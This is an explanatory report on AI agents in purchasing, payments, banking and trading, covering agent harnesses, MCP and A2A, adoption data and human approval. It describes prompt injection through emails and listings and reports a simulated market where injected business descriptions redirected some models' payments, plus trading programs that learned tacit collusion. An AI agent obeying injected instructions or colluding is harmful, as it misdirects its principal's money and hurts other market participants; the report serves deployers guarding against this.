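# AI agents acting on financial, logistics, infrastructure, healthcare and defence systems, and on each other

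## What an AI agent is and how it reaches other systems

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text) together with software that lets it act on other computer systems, read the results and continue. An agent with the right access can open an invoice, compare it with the order and pay it, whereas a chatbot can answer a question about the invoice. Organisations now attach agents to systems that hold money, freight bookings, patient records and military plans. Most of those systems were designed when their users were people, or programs that people had written for one purpose. Agents now sometimes deal with other agents that work for somebody else.

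### The loop and its parts

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describe an agent by its loop: it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. ("Plans" is shorthand. They mean that the model produces output which, coming from a person, one would call planning, and they make no claim about what goes on underneath.)

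The model itself only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, turns that text into actions. The harness first sends the model its instructions, the task, and a list of tools with a description of each. The model's reply may name a tool and fill in its inputs, for example to look up the stock of a particular item. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. Each such action is called a tool call. The loop ends when a reply contains no further request, or when the harness reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. Reid and colleagues also use the term "scaffold" for the extra software that supplies tools, memory and the like, though many writers use "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably.

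Because the model does not act on other systems directly, any hard limit on the agent has to be built into the harness, the tools, or the system the agent is trying to reach. An instruction to the model only makes some outputs more likely than others.

Tool design matters because the model has only the tools' descriptions to go on. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a coding agent that kept getting file locations wrong after it moved out of its starting folder. The engineers stopped the mistakes without changing the model, by making the tool accept only full file paths.

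### What differs from older automation

Older automation also runs in a loop. A stock program, for example, might read a shelf count every night and order 100 cases of saline whenever the count drops below 40, then repeat. Reid and colleagues count such rule-based systems, along with chess engines and self-driving cars, as agents in a broader sense. Older automation of this kind differs in where the next action comes from. A programmer wrote the stock program's one request in advance, and a manager could have read it before the program ever ran.

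Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction, even among systems that contain a language model. It defines a workflow as a system in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that much of what firms sell as agents is closer to a workflow.

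People give agents more freedom because fixed rules fail when circumstances change. If a supplier discontinues a product, a stock program keeps ordering it, while an agent can read the notice, search the catalogue and order the replacement. But then nobody has read the request before the agent sends it. The receiving system typically checks only that a request has the right form and comes from a valid account. Even before agents, it relied on whoever wrote the sending program to make sure the request was sensible.

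A rule that orders correctly at a count of 39 will do so every time, but a successful test of an agent is weaker evidence that it will succeed again. Reid and colleagues note that language models respond to small changes in wording, lose track of a task over long stretches of text and often misstate their confidence. They add that agents do best in programming, where tests expose errors quickly, and worse where nothing checks a plan and early errors compound. Ordering supplies looks more like the second case, because nothing flags a wrong quantity until the truck arrives.

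### Placing an order: API, web page, email, telephone

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that one program may send to another, and the replies it gets. Suppose that a medical supplier offers an API for orders. (The supplier, the field names and the prices are invented.) A hospital's program sends this:

```
POST /orders
{
  "item": "saline-0.9-1L",
  "unit": "case",
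  "quantity": 100,
  "deliver_to": "Main stores",
  "deliver_by": "2026-10-14"
}
```

and the supplier's program replies:

```
201 Created
{
  "order_id": "88213",
  "status": "accepted",
  "total_usd": 5000
}
```

The first line of the request is an instruction to the supplier's program to create an order, and the labelled fields contain the details. The reply confirms the order and includes a reference number and a price of $50 a case.

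Suppose a case holds 12 bags and the ward's note asked for 1,200 bags. If the agent enters 1,200 as the quantity but leaves the unit as "case", the request is just as valid. The system again replies "accepted", now with a total of $60,000.

Many suppliers have no API or offer one only to large customers. Without API access, an agent has to use web pages, email or the telephone, as a person would. For a web page, the harness gives the model a screenshot, the model outputs an action such as clicking a button or typing 100 in a field, and the harness carries it out and takes a new screenshot. For email, the harness passes incoming messages to the model as text and sends the model's replies. For phone calls, one program turns the other party's speech into text and another turns the model's text into speech.

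An agent can send the same order by any of these routes, but the replies differ considerably. The API returns an order number in a dedicated field. A web page may show a green banner. A sales clerk may write back "no problem, though half of it might be Thursday", and the model's next step depends on how it interprets that. All of these, including the API, are human-designed interfaces, built on the assumption that a person, or a program with one fixed purpose, would use them.

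### Two protocols: MCP and A2A

An agent used to need separate connecting code for each system it had to reach. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 to replace that code with one open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes models as "trapped behind information silos". An organisation places a program called an MCP server in front of a system, usually on top of its existing API. The server sends the agent's harness a list of available tools, each described in ordinary language, and the harness passes the list to the model. The supplier's order API, for example, might appear to the model as a tool named "place_order" with a sentence on when to use it.

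A major revision came out on 28 July 2026. Two of the changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists bear on orders and payments:

- The name of the tool now travels in a header, the outer label of the request, so that a gateway between agent and server can allow or refuse a call without opening the rest.
- A server can answer that it needs something more, such as a confirmation, and the agent's side then repeats the call with the answer attached. Whether a person or the model supplies that answer depends on how the agent's owner has set up the software.

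The MCP standard is popular with developers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the standard's development kits, though download counts show little about the agents in use.

On 9 April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents find and message one another. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a client agent, which formulates a task, from a remote agent, which carries it out. The remote agent's owner publishes an Agent Card, a short structured file that lists what the agent can do. The client agent reads the card and sends a task, and the two exchange messages until the remote agent returns a result. This may take seconds, or days when people are involved.

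Google then donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, as Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc reported in June 2025 in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*. The first stable version followed in March 2026 and lets publishers sign their cards cryptographically. Since August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, has hosted both A2A and MCP.

The usual summary is that MCP connects an agent to tools and A2A connects it to other agents. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations, lands in major cloud platforms* gives roughly this summary, with MCP for internal tools and A2A for traffic between organisations. This is adequate as an introduction, but it does not cover what the receiving agent does with a task. A separate post from the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that A2A leaves this out.

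The protocol also has more declared supporters than working Agent Cards. The foundation counts over 150 organisations that support it, whereas API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 that publish a card. A program that follows the standard could read the cards of ten of them.

### How one agent affects another

Two agents can affect each other even if they share no protocol and neither owner arranged it. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects what the other does, and their examples fall into three kinds of channel.

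The simplest way for one agent to reach another is a direct message, sent over A2A or by ordinary email, which the second agent reads and acts on. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says a merit of A2A is that agents can delegate this way "without a human brokering the handoff".

An agent can also sit behind an API. The caller sends a structured request and receives a structured reply, as in the saline order, but a model works out how to fulfil the request. The reply need not reveal that a model was involved. Similarly, a company that built a service for human customers may be serving their agents without knowing it. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have started to appear as "users" of such services.

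Finally, two agents may be linked through a record they both use, such as a stock level, a calendar or a delivery status. One changes the record, and the other reads it an hour later and acts. They exchange no messages, so a list of the agents that a deployer's agent sends messages to will miss this link, which may well be the most common kind. In their consultations, Reid and colleagues found almost no organisations that deliberately connect agents across business functions, but they point out that office agents working for different people can interact through shared documents, calendars and code. It is therefore better for a deployer to check who else writes to the records its agent reads.

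Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a database entry, that the agent treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, with no reliable barrier between them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions get an agent to download malware. A catalogue entry or a delivery note could also carry such instructions.

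### An invented example: the saline order

In this invented example, a hospital runs a purchasing agent that places 1,000 orders a month with one supplier, or about 45 each working day, for saline and other supplies. The orders average $5,000 each, for a total of $5 million a month. The supplier's sales agent answers the hospital's agent and books transport with a carrier's agent. When the goods have arrived, the hospital's payment agent pays for them.

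The hospital is the principal of the purchasing and payment agents, meaning the organisation they act for. The supplier, its sales agent and the carrier are the hospital's counterparties, although the hospital never deals with the carrier directly.

Each of these steps used to pass across somebody's desk.

| Link (invented) | How one side reaches the other | What a clerk used to notice |
|---|---|---|
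| Purchasing agent to sales agent | A direct message about price and date, then the order request shown above | The hospital's buyer: the storeroom cannot hold 1,200 cases. The supplier's order clerk: this customer normally takes 100, so ring and ask. |
| Sales agent to carrier's agent | A request to the carrier's booking API, with an agent behind it | The dispatcher: this is over 14 tonnes for a hospital that usually gets little more than one, and its loading dock closes at four. |
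| Carrier's agent and purchasing agent to payment agent | A shared record: the carrier's agent writes "delivered" beside the order, and the payment agent reads both | The stores clerk: the entry reads "delivered", but there is nothing on the dock. |
| Payment agent to the hospital's bank | A request to the bank's payment API | The accounts clerk: the supplier's bank details changed last week, and nobody has telephoned to ask why. |

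The order request has no field for the size of the storeroom or for what the hospital usually orders. The human buyer knew the size from having walked into the storeroom, and the order clerk remembered the usual order. If the purchasing agent now mistakes bags for cases, the sales agent receives a well-formed order from a customer in good standing, the carrier's agent receives an ordinary booking, and the payment agent finds a delivery that matches the order. The hospital still pays $60,000 for 14 tonnes of saline, even if every agent after the first does its own task correctly.

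## Finding out how far agents are in use and what they may do alone

A hospital that announces "AI agents in purchasing" might be running the whole invented chain from the saline example, in which nobody reads an order before it goes out. It might also have a program that drafts orders for a buyer, who corrects them and sends them herself. The same announcement would fit both. Four questions tell them apart:

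1. What can the agent change? An agent that only reads stock levels can give bad advice, while one that places orders can spend $60,000 by mistake.
2. Through which interface does it act? A supplier's order API takes orders and little else. A web browser lets the agent do anything that a logged-in buyer could do.
3. Whose agents are on the other side? The hospital can inspect and change its own payment agent, but not the supplier's sales agent.
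4. What does a person approve before it takes effect? "Human oversight" may mean that a buyer agrees to each order, or that somebody skims a report on Fridays.

Public evidence on agents in general is reasonably good for the first two questions and thin for the others.

### What agents can change

One way to find out how agents are used is to look at the tools developers build for them. Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for *How are AI agents used?*. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute and at Oxford, found the servers on GitHub, where developers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or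 sending a payment. To check the sorting, fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Over the sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% of use to 65%. This measure is rather coarse, because a server usually bundles several tools and Stein counts one download as one use of each. A developer who installs a server only to read from it therefore still adds to the total for any action tools it contains.

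The number of public servers that can make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, from roughly 4,900 to 177,000. Comparing servers with tools is rough, but it suggests that payments mostly kept pace with everything else.

Stein matched action tools to occupations and ranked the occupations by a US government survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes work such as systems administration. Among high-stakes occupations, financial ones stand out because they have many more action tools than the overall pattern predicts, although that pattern is weak, with the fitted curve explaining about 3% of the variation between occupations. In other high-stakes work, the tools tend to cover the safer parts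 of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

A published tool may go unused, so data on what agents actually do is useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which customers build their own software on Claude. Claude classified each call using the text around it, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, each with no more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

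In a sample of that size, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. Whether that is a small number depends on what the other calls were for. Suppose the invented purchasing agent makes 125 tool calls for each order. The first 124 read stock counts, search the catalogue, compare prices and check delivery dates. The last one, 0.8% of the total, places the order, which the supplier will not take back. In a month the agent makes 125,000 calls, 99.2% of them harmless, and places 1,000 orders that commit the hospital to $5 million of purchases.

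Anthropic also could not link API calls into sessions, so it could not see what a series of calls added up to, and judging each call alone could understate the risk. For example, an agent can change a delivery address back, but that does little good if a truck has already left. Judging calls this way could also overstate the risk, because Anthropic cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in its sample went through, and it believes that many of the most alarming calls were tests.

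### Which interfaces agents act through

Stein also separated narrow tools, which give access to one service, such as a company's API, from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, or run any code it writes. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads.

About 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools, which let agents read data, were narrow. Judging by downloads, agents read mostly through narrow connections and get much of their power to act through broad ones.

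This makes permissions harder to set. A hospital can give its agent a tool that reads the supplier's catalogue and withhold the one that places orders. But if the agent has a browser and the buyer's login, permission to use the browser lets it do both on the supplier's site. Stein makes the same point by comparing a cryptocurrency transfer tool, whose risks are clear from what it does, with a browser tool, which can download a needed file or malware.

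Browser tools also make the figures by sector less reliable. Stein's method can count how often developers install a browser tool, but not what agents do with it. An agent that orders saline through a supplier's website may therefore be counted under software tools, and the share of agents doing commercial or clinical work could be higher than the download figures indicate.

### Whose agents are on the other side

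In mid-2026, most organisations had not connected their agents to those of other organisations. In their consultations, Reid and colleagues found almost no deliberate links across business functions. They found two common kinds of deployment. Some firms provide agents to staff for coding, research or scheduling, where a person or an automatic test can check the output. Others offer customers tightly limited agents that extract information from submitted documents or answer questions from a handbook.

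Some customer-facing systems contain several agents, but these interact very little. One agent decides what a query is about and passes it, with the whole conversation, to a specialist agent. Often only one agent is active at a time. Coding is the exception, since commercial coding agents now start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

This evidence comes from a small group at one point in time. Reid and colleagues thank ten people by name for the consultations. A firm can also report only the links it knows about, so one whose customers have begun to send agents may say in good faith that it deals with no agents.

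### What a person approves

Anthropic reports that 80% of the sampled tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures may suggest more human oversight than there was. A safeguard could be a limit on the agent's permissions, which doesn't require a person's involvement, and a person can be involved without approving what the agent does. Claude also sometimes counted a person as involved when an agent was screening messages from the public, though the people who wrote them had no control over the agent.

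In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved but sometimes wrong when it found one, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. At least 27% of the sample, or about 270,000 calls, showed no human involvement. A person may still have reviewed some of those actions, because a customer's own software can hold an action for review after the call has left Anthropic's system.

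The percentages also don't show how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls a person approved. It could be nearly all of them if developers required approval where mistakes are permanent, or very few if they required it wherever review was easiest.

In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A purchasing agent can find an item, fill in a quantity and send the order in fewer steps, so a limit that seems cautious for a coding agent may not stop it from ordering without review.

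Published descriptions of agents seldom show what the agents may do alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviews 63 public documents about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Tool use was clear in 40 of them, and monitoring or records of the agent's actions were clear in 37. But as the review points out, evidence that an agent called an API does not show who authorised the call or whether a checkpoint came first. A deployer will usually have to ask the vendor, and should request an answer specific enough to test.

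The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries, proposed a rule of this kind in June 2026. Reuters (2026) reported that the board's draft practices would have firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. With a $10,000 limit, the invented hospital's agent could place its ordinary $5,000 orders alone, but the mistaken $60,000 order would need a human buyer's approval.

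### Why the measures give different pictures

Finance accounts for at most a few percent of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled. But in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial firms said they were actively adopting agents. That figure includes the 29% that were still piloting them, while the other 23% had gone further. The centre surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026.

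People have described the same result differently. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says the 52% are "experimenting" with agents. The centre's executive director, Bryan Zhang, says in Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services* that agentic systems "have crossed into the mainstream". The 23%, which leaves out pilots, is the better guide to working deployments. Young technology-based firms ("fintechs") lead traditional institutions by 57% to 45% on active adoption, but by only 25% to 23% without pilots.

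Even the 23% may be too high. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that those keener on AI were probably more likely to answer. More than a third of respondents had fewer than 50 employees, so the result is weak evidence about large banks.

Still, the survey and the tool calls do not contradict each other. A firm counts once in a survey whether its agent makes ten calls a month or ten million. In a sample of calls, the busiest agents dominate, and coding agents are very busy because they read and edit files over and over. The invented hospital would look different in each of the four sources:

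| Source | What it counts | What it would register of the hospital's purchasing agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A sample of tool calls on its own API | Some of the 125,000 calls a month if the agent runs on Claude through that API; otherwise nothing |
| Stein | Public MCP tools and their downloads | One download if the hospital installed a public server; nothing if its staff wrote a private one |
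| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Firms' descriptions of themselves | In a similar survey of hospitals, one "yes", the same as for a trial on a single ward |
| Reid and colleagues | Conversations with selected firms | A rare case, because the agent deals with a supplier's agent by design |

The largest gap in Stein's data is that it leaves out private tools. An organisation that connects an agent to its own payment system or patient records has little reason to publish the connection, so the public count is a minimum. Downloads also overrepresent software developers. Software and IT servers make up 90% of downloads in Stein's main data but 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, and Anthropic's figure for software engineering is lower still.

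Newer work supplies some of the missing data. *MCP-Eco* (2026) links MCP servers to the projects whose configuration files name them. A configuration entry is better evidence of use than a download, because it shows that somebody has set up an agent to connect to the server, though the agent may never have called it. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 gives monthly results for its API separately from those for its chat and office products. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but only of its coding agent.

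It is reasonable to conclude from this evidence that agents are still in early use and that a typical agent's actions are mostly reversible. About half of the calls are for software, where tests catch many mistakes. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted limit their agents to work that somebody can check, or to narrow tasks with strict limits. More of the financial adopters are piloting agents than running them at scale.

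These averages are much less useful to someone about to connect an agent to a supplier or a bank, because the harm will come from a few unusual calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier". The figures are also going out of date. None of the three numerical studies has data from after February 2026, and in the thirteen months before that, downloads of the servers Stein tracked rose from about 80,000 to 14 million.

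A deployer can get a better number from the agent's own logs. The hospital could list every kind of call that spends money, moves goods or changes a record that someone else acts on, then count how often each occurs and note who approves it and when. The list for the invented purchasing agent might have three or four lines. If it showed no approver for "place order", that would matter more than the other 99.2% of the agent's calls.

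## Agents in payments, banking and trading

In finance, the rare call that matters usually moves money, and the cost of a mistake depends on whether the payment system lets anyone dispute or reverse the payment. A customer can dispute a card purchase for weeks, but nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer. Even a small trade can change the price that other firms' programs react to. The four questions therefore have different answers for agents that shop, work inside a bank or trade.

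| | Shopping for a customer | Working inside a bank | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent change? | The customer's balance, and what arrives at the door | Account records, refunds, a block on a payment | The firm's holdings and the market price |
| Through which interface? | A shop's website or API, plus a card or digital wallet | The bank's internal systems | An exchange's order API |
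| Who is on the other side? | Shops, and sometimes shops' agents | Customers, staff and fraudsters | Other firms' programs, usually anonymous |
| What does a person approve? | Anything from each basket to a monthly limit | It varies, and US regulators are now asking | Usually the strategy and its limits, not each order |

### Live payments and pilots

The payments industry uses the term "agentic commerce" for purchases in which an agent does some of the shopping and may also pay. The industry's announcements mix working services with trials and one-off demonstrations.

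The largest count comes from China, where the payment company Alipay announced in 2026 that its AI Pay service had passed 120 million transactions in a week. Users of Alibaba's Qwen chatbot, for instance, can order food and drink without leaving the chat. But this count does not show how many customers confirmed the payment on screen, and a customer who asks for a particular coffee and then taps "yes" has delegated very little to the agent.

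In the United States, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025. FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* reports that it began with US sellers on Etsy and merchants on Shopify, and that Walmart and PayPal soon joined. OpenAI later scaled it back, according to an assessment quoted in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. ChatGPT now helps people find products, which they then buy in the merchant's or a partner's app.

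Mastercard's Agent Pay, which recognises and authenticates agents, is also live in the United States. Westpac NZ (2026) announced New Zealand's first authenticated agent transactions in February and listed pilots in Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Latin America. Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce* describes one live transaction in Europe with the bank ING and the payment processor Worldline. One transaction proves that the connections work with real money, but it is not evidence of demand.

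Visa names nine early Australian partners in its Agentic Ready programme, including ANZ and NAB. The programme lets institutions test agent payments in a controlled environment, according to eCommerceNews Australia. Common technical rules are even less advanced. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, published only a draft framework for agent payments in September 2026.

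Outside these schemes, agents may also be using shops' ordinary checkouts. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at UK online retailers, reports a belief among them that agents were already buying on their sites. At the British retailer John Lewis, agents' share of searches rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, but this figure doesn't cover purchases. Customers seem more cautious about letting agents pay. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) cites PYMNTS research in which half of Americans had bought something with AI's help, but only 24% of consumers would let an agent shop and pay.

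### One card purchase, step by step

CommBank's *Unlocking the agent-to-agent AI opportunity* (2026), from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, uses the example of an employee who asks an assistant to book a flight to Melbourne for a Tuesday-morning meeting. In the version that goes wrong, the agent books Brisbane. On a typical card system, the purchase would go like this:

1. Request. The employee types one sentence. If she were booking for herself, she would settle the missing details as she went, such as whether to fly on Monday night. The agent has to get them from the company's travel policy or guess.
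2. Choice. The agent messages the travel company's booking agent and picks a flight. A person used to see the city, date and total on a page before pressing "Pay", and after that nobody checked whether it was the right purchase. CommBank's agent may pause here for approval or go straight on.
3. Credential. The agent needs something that lets it charge the card. It could type the card number into a website, but anyone who gained control of the agent would then have a number that works almost anywhere. A token is safer. It is a substitute number that the card network can restrict to one agent or shop, and cancel without replacing the card. Some schemes add a signed mandate that records what the customer agreed to.
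4. Authorisation. The travel company's bank sends the amount and the merchant's name through the card network to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks the account, the credit limit and signs of fraud, and replies within seconds. It may also ask for a code from the cardholder's phone, which a person used to read and enter. The request does not normally include the destination, so Brisbane passes.
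5. Settlement. The banks exchange the money, usually a day or more later. Nobody at the customer's end acted at this step before agents either.
6. Dispute. The employee notices the charge and asks the issuing bank to take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. The bank considers whether she authorised the payment and whether the merchant supplied what it sold.

A chargeback is poorly suited to the mistaken Brisbane booking, because the employee let the agent buy a ticket and the airline is ready to fly her there. The agent made the mistake, but its developer is not a party to an ordinary card dispute. CommBank says nobody can yet be certain who is at fault in such a case. It advises businesses to cover agents' mistakes in their contracts and to give the agent a separate card with a strict limit. A limit would address another of CommBank's concerns, an agent that books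 100 flights in two minutes, but it would not prevent the purchase of one affordable flight to the wrong city.

*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, raises a related legal problem, which is that some requirements of payment law assume predictable behaviour and agents do not behave predictably. The same instruction from the employee could produce a different booking tomorrow, so her consent to the instruction is weaker evidence that she agreed to any particular payment than pressing the "Pay" button was.

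Six banks raised the dispute problem publicly on 22 September 2026, when ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for agentic commerce. As PYMNTS reports, they want customers and merchants to have choice and control over how they pay and get paid. They warn that liability is unclear and that disputes leave out some of the companies involved. The Straits Times lists the proposals they plan to take to policymakers:

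- Companies should disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction and be more open about how agents make decisions.
- Customers' data should have safeguards.
- Customers and merchants should be free to choose their agent services, and different systems should work together.

Disclosure would help the issuing bank most directly, because the bank could apply different fraud checks to an agent's purchase and would know whom to contact about a mistake. The banks also object to agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. This objection protects customers, but it also suits banks that earn money from cards. The six banks do not oppose the technology itself. ING, for example, took part in the European transaction with Mastercard and is one of Visa's Australian partners.

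### Payments that nobody can recall

A cryptocurrency transfer has far fewer steps. The agent's software signs the transfer with a private key, a secret number that controls the funds, and sends it to the network. The computers that keep the shared ledger check the signature and the balance, then record the transfer. No issuing bank looks for fraud, and there is no chargeback. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, the payer gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. (Issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but a freeze is not a refund.)

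Suppose the invented hospital's payment agent receives a forged notice with new payment details for the saline supplier. If the agent pays a $5,000 invoice by card, the hospital can dispute the charge, but it cannot reverse a cryptocurrency payment. If the agent pays by bank transfer, the hospital's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money but may find the account empty. The hospital therefore has to check any cryptocurrency payment before it is signed, for example by using a wallet that requires a second person's key for all but small sums.

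Very small payments could make disputes impractical even on a card network. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* describes Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, which is for services that agents buy from each other at very high volume and very low value. Reviewing a disputed one-cent payment costs far more than one cent. A limit on each payment does little to protect the customer when payments are this small, so the customer needs a limit on the daily total.

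### When both sides have agents

When the shop has an agent too, the price and the choice of product depend on how the two agents interact. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market to study this (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). Language-model agents represented both customers and businesses. Markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the customers, menus and prices were synthetic. A customer's agent might have to find a certain dish at a restaurant with live music. It searched, messaged the restaurants' agents, received priced offers and paid for one.

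The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. They set the value at twice the average price of the items, or at zero if the purchase missed any requirement. For example, a customer who pays the average price of $10 for a dish gains $10 if the purchase meets every requirement, but loses $10 if the restaurant lacks the live music they asked for.

When search was easy, with the three best matches supplied for each request, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. Bansal and colleagues see this as the main attraction of such markets, because an agent can easily ask many businesses about details their websites leave out.

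Longer lists of search results reduced customers' total gain. As the researchers raised the number of results from three towards 100, the gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. The rate was lowest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, and even then the third offer won only 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business could gain more from answering quickly than from improving what it sells. At these rates, a supplier with a slow agent, or a human sales clerk, could lose orders to a worse competitor. The rates do not measure how much customers lost, since the first offer may also be the best.

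Some businesses in the simulation used false credentials or prompt injection in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had injected the instructions.

Developers have since released stronger models than any in the study, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But a deployer can guard against first-offer bias whichever model it uses. The harness could withhold the payment tool until three offers have arrived or a deadline has passed.

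Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings to test whether the side with the stronger model gets better terms. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents bargained over Slack, and nobody could step in. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs were honoured. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

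Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku as both buyer and seller. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the mean price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

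People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

The dollar amounts are a poor guide to business contracts because the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and Anthropic was comparing its own products. The survey result matters more for a deployer, because the hospital's buyers could be happy with their agent while it overpaid on every order. To find out, they would have to compare its prices with earlier contracts or with quotes that a person obtained.

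### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Traders have used automatic programs for decades, and most of the evidence on how these programs affect each other comes from systems without language models. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, a technique called reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues mention that such programs are already in use, in an order type at the Nasdaq exchange and in trading bots on large digital platforms.

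A simplified example with invented numbers shows why traders might gain from buying less. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Each share they buy raises the price by $1, and all the shares trade at the final price. If both traders buy four shares, the price rises by $8, and each makes $4 a share, or $16 in total. If both buy three, the price rises by $6, and each makes $6 a share, or $18 in total. But if one buys four and the other three, the first makes $20 and the second $15. Each trader is therefore tempted to buy more, and competition should push them both back to $16.

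Dou and colleagues placed two programs in a richer version of this market, where other traders also buy and sell at random. Each program keeps a table that estimates how profitable each trade size is in each situation, as defined by the last price and the asset's last and current value. After a trade, the program updates one entry:

```
new estimate = (1 - a) × old estimate
             + a × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)
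```

Here *a* is the weight on the latest result, and 0.95 makes future profit count slightly less than present profit. At first the program often picks trade sizes at random, and later it almost always picks the size with the highest estimate. The programs exchange no messages and have no information about who else is trading. Even so, they learned to make smaller trades and earned more than traders would if they competed with each other.

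When there was little random trading, the last price was a good indication of whether the other program had kept its trades small. The programs kept their trades small after a moderate price move but traded aggressively after a large one. The aggressive trading reduced profits for both and so worked as a punishment.

When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this, but the programs still learned to avoid large trades. If a large trade lost money through bad luck, the program gave trades of that size a very low estimate, stopped making them, and so never corrected the estimate. If a large trade did well through good luck, the program gave it a high estimate but repeated it until the estimate came down. Because only the bad luck had a lasting effect, large trades disappeared over time. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

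In both cases other investors were worse off, because the market was harder to trade in and prices reflected the assets' true value less accurately.

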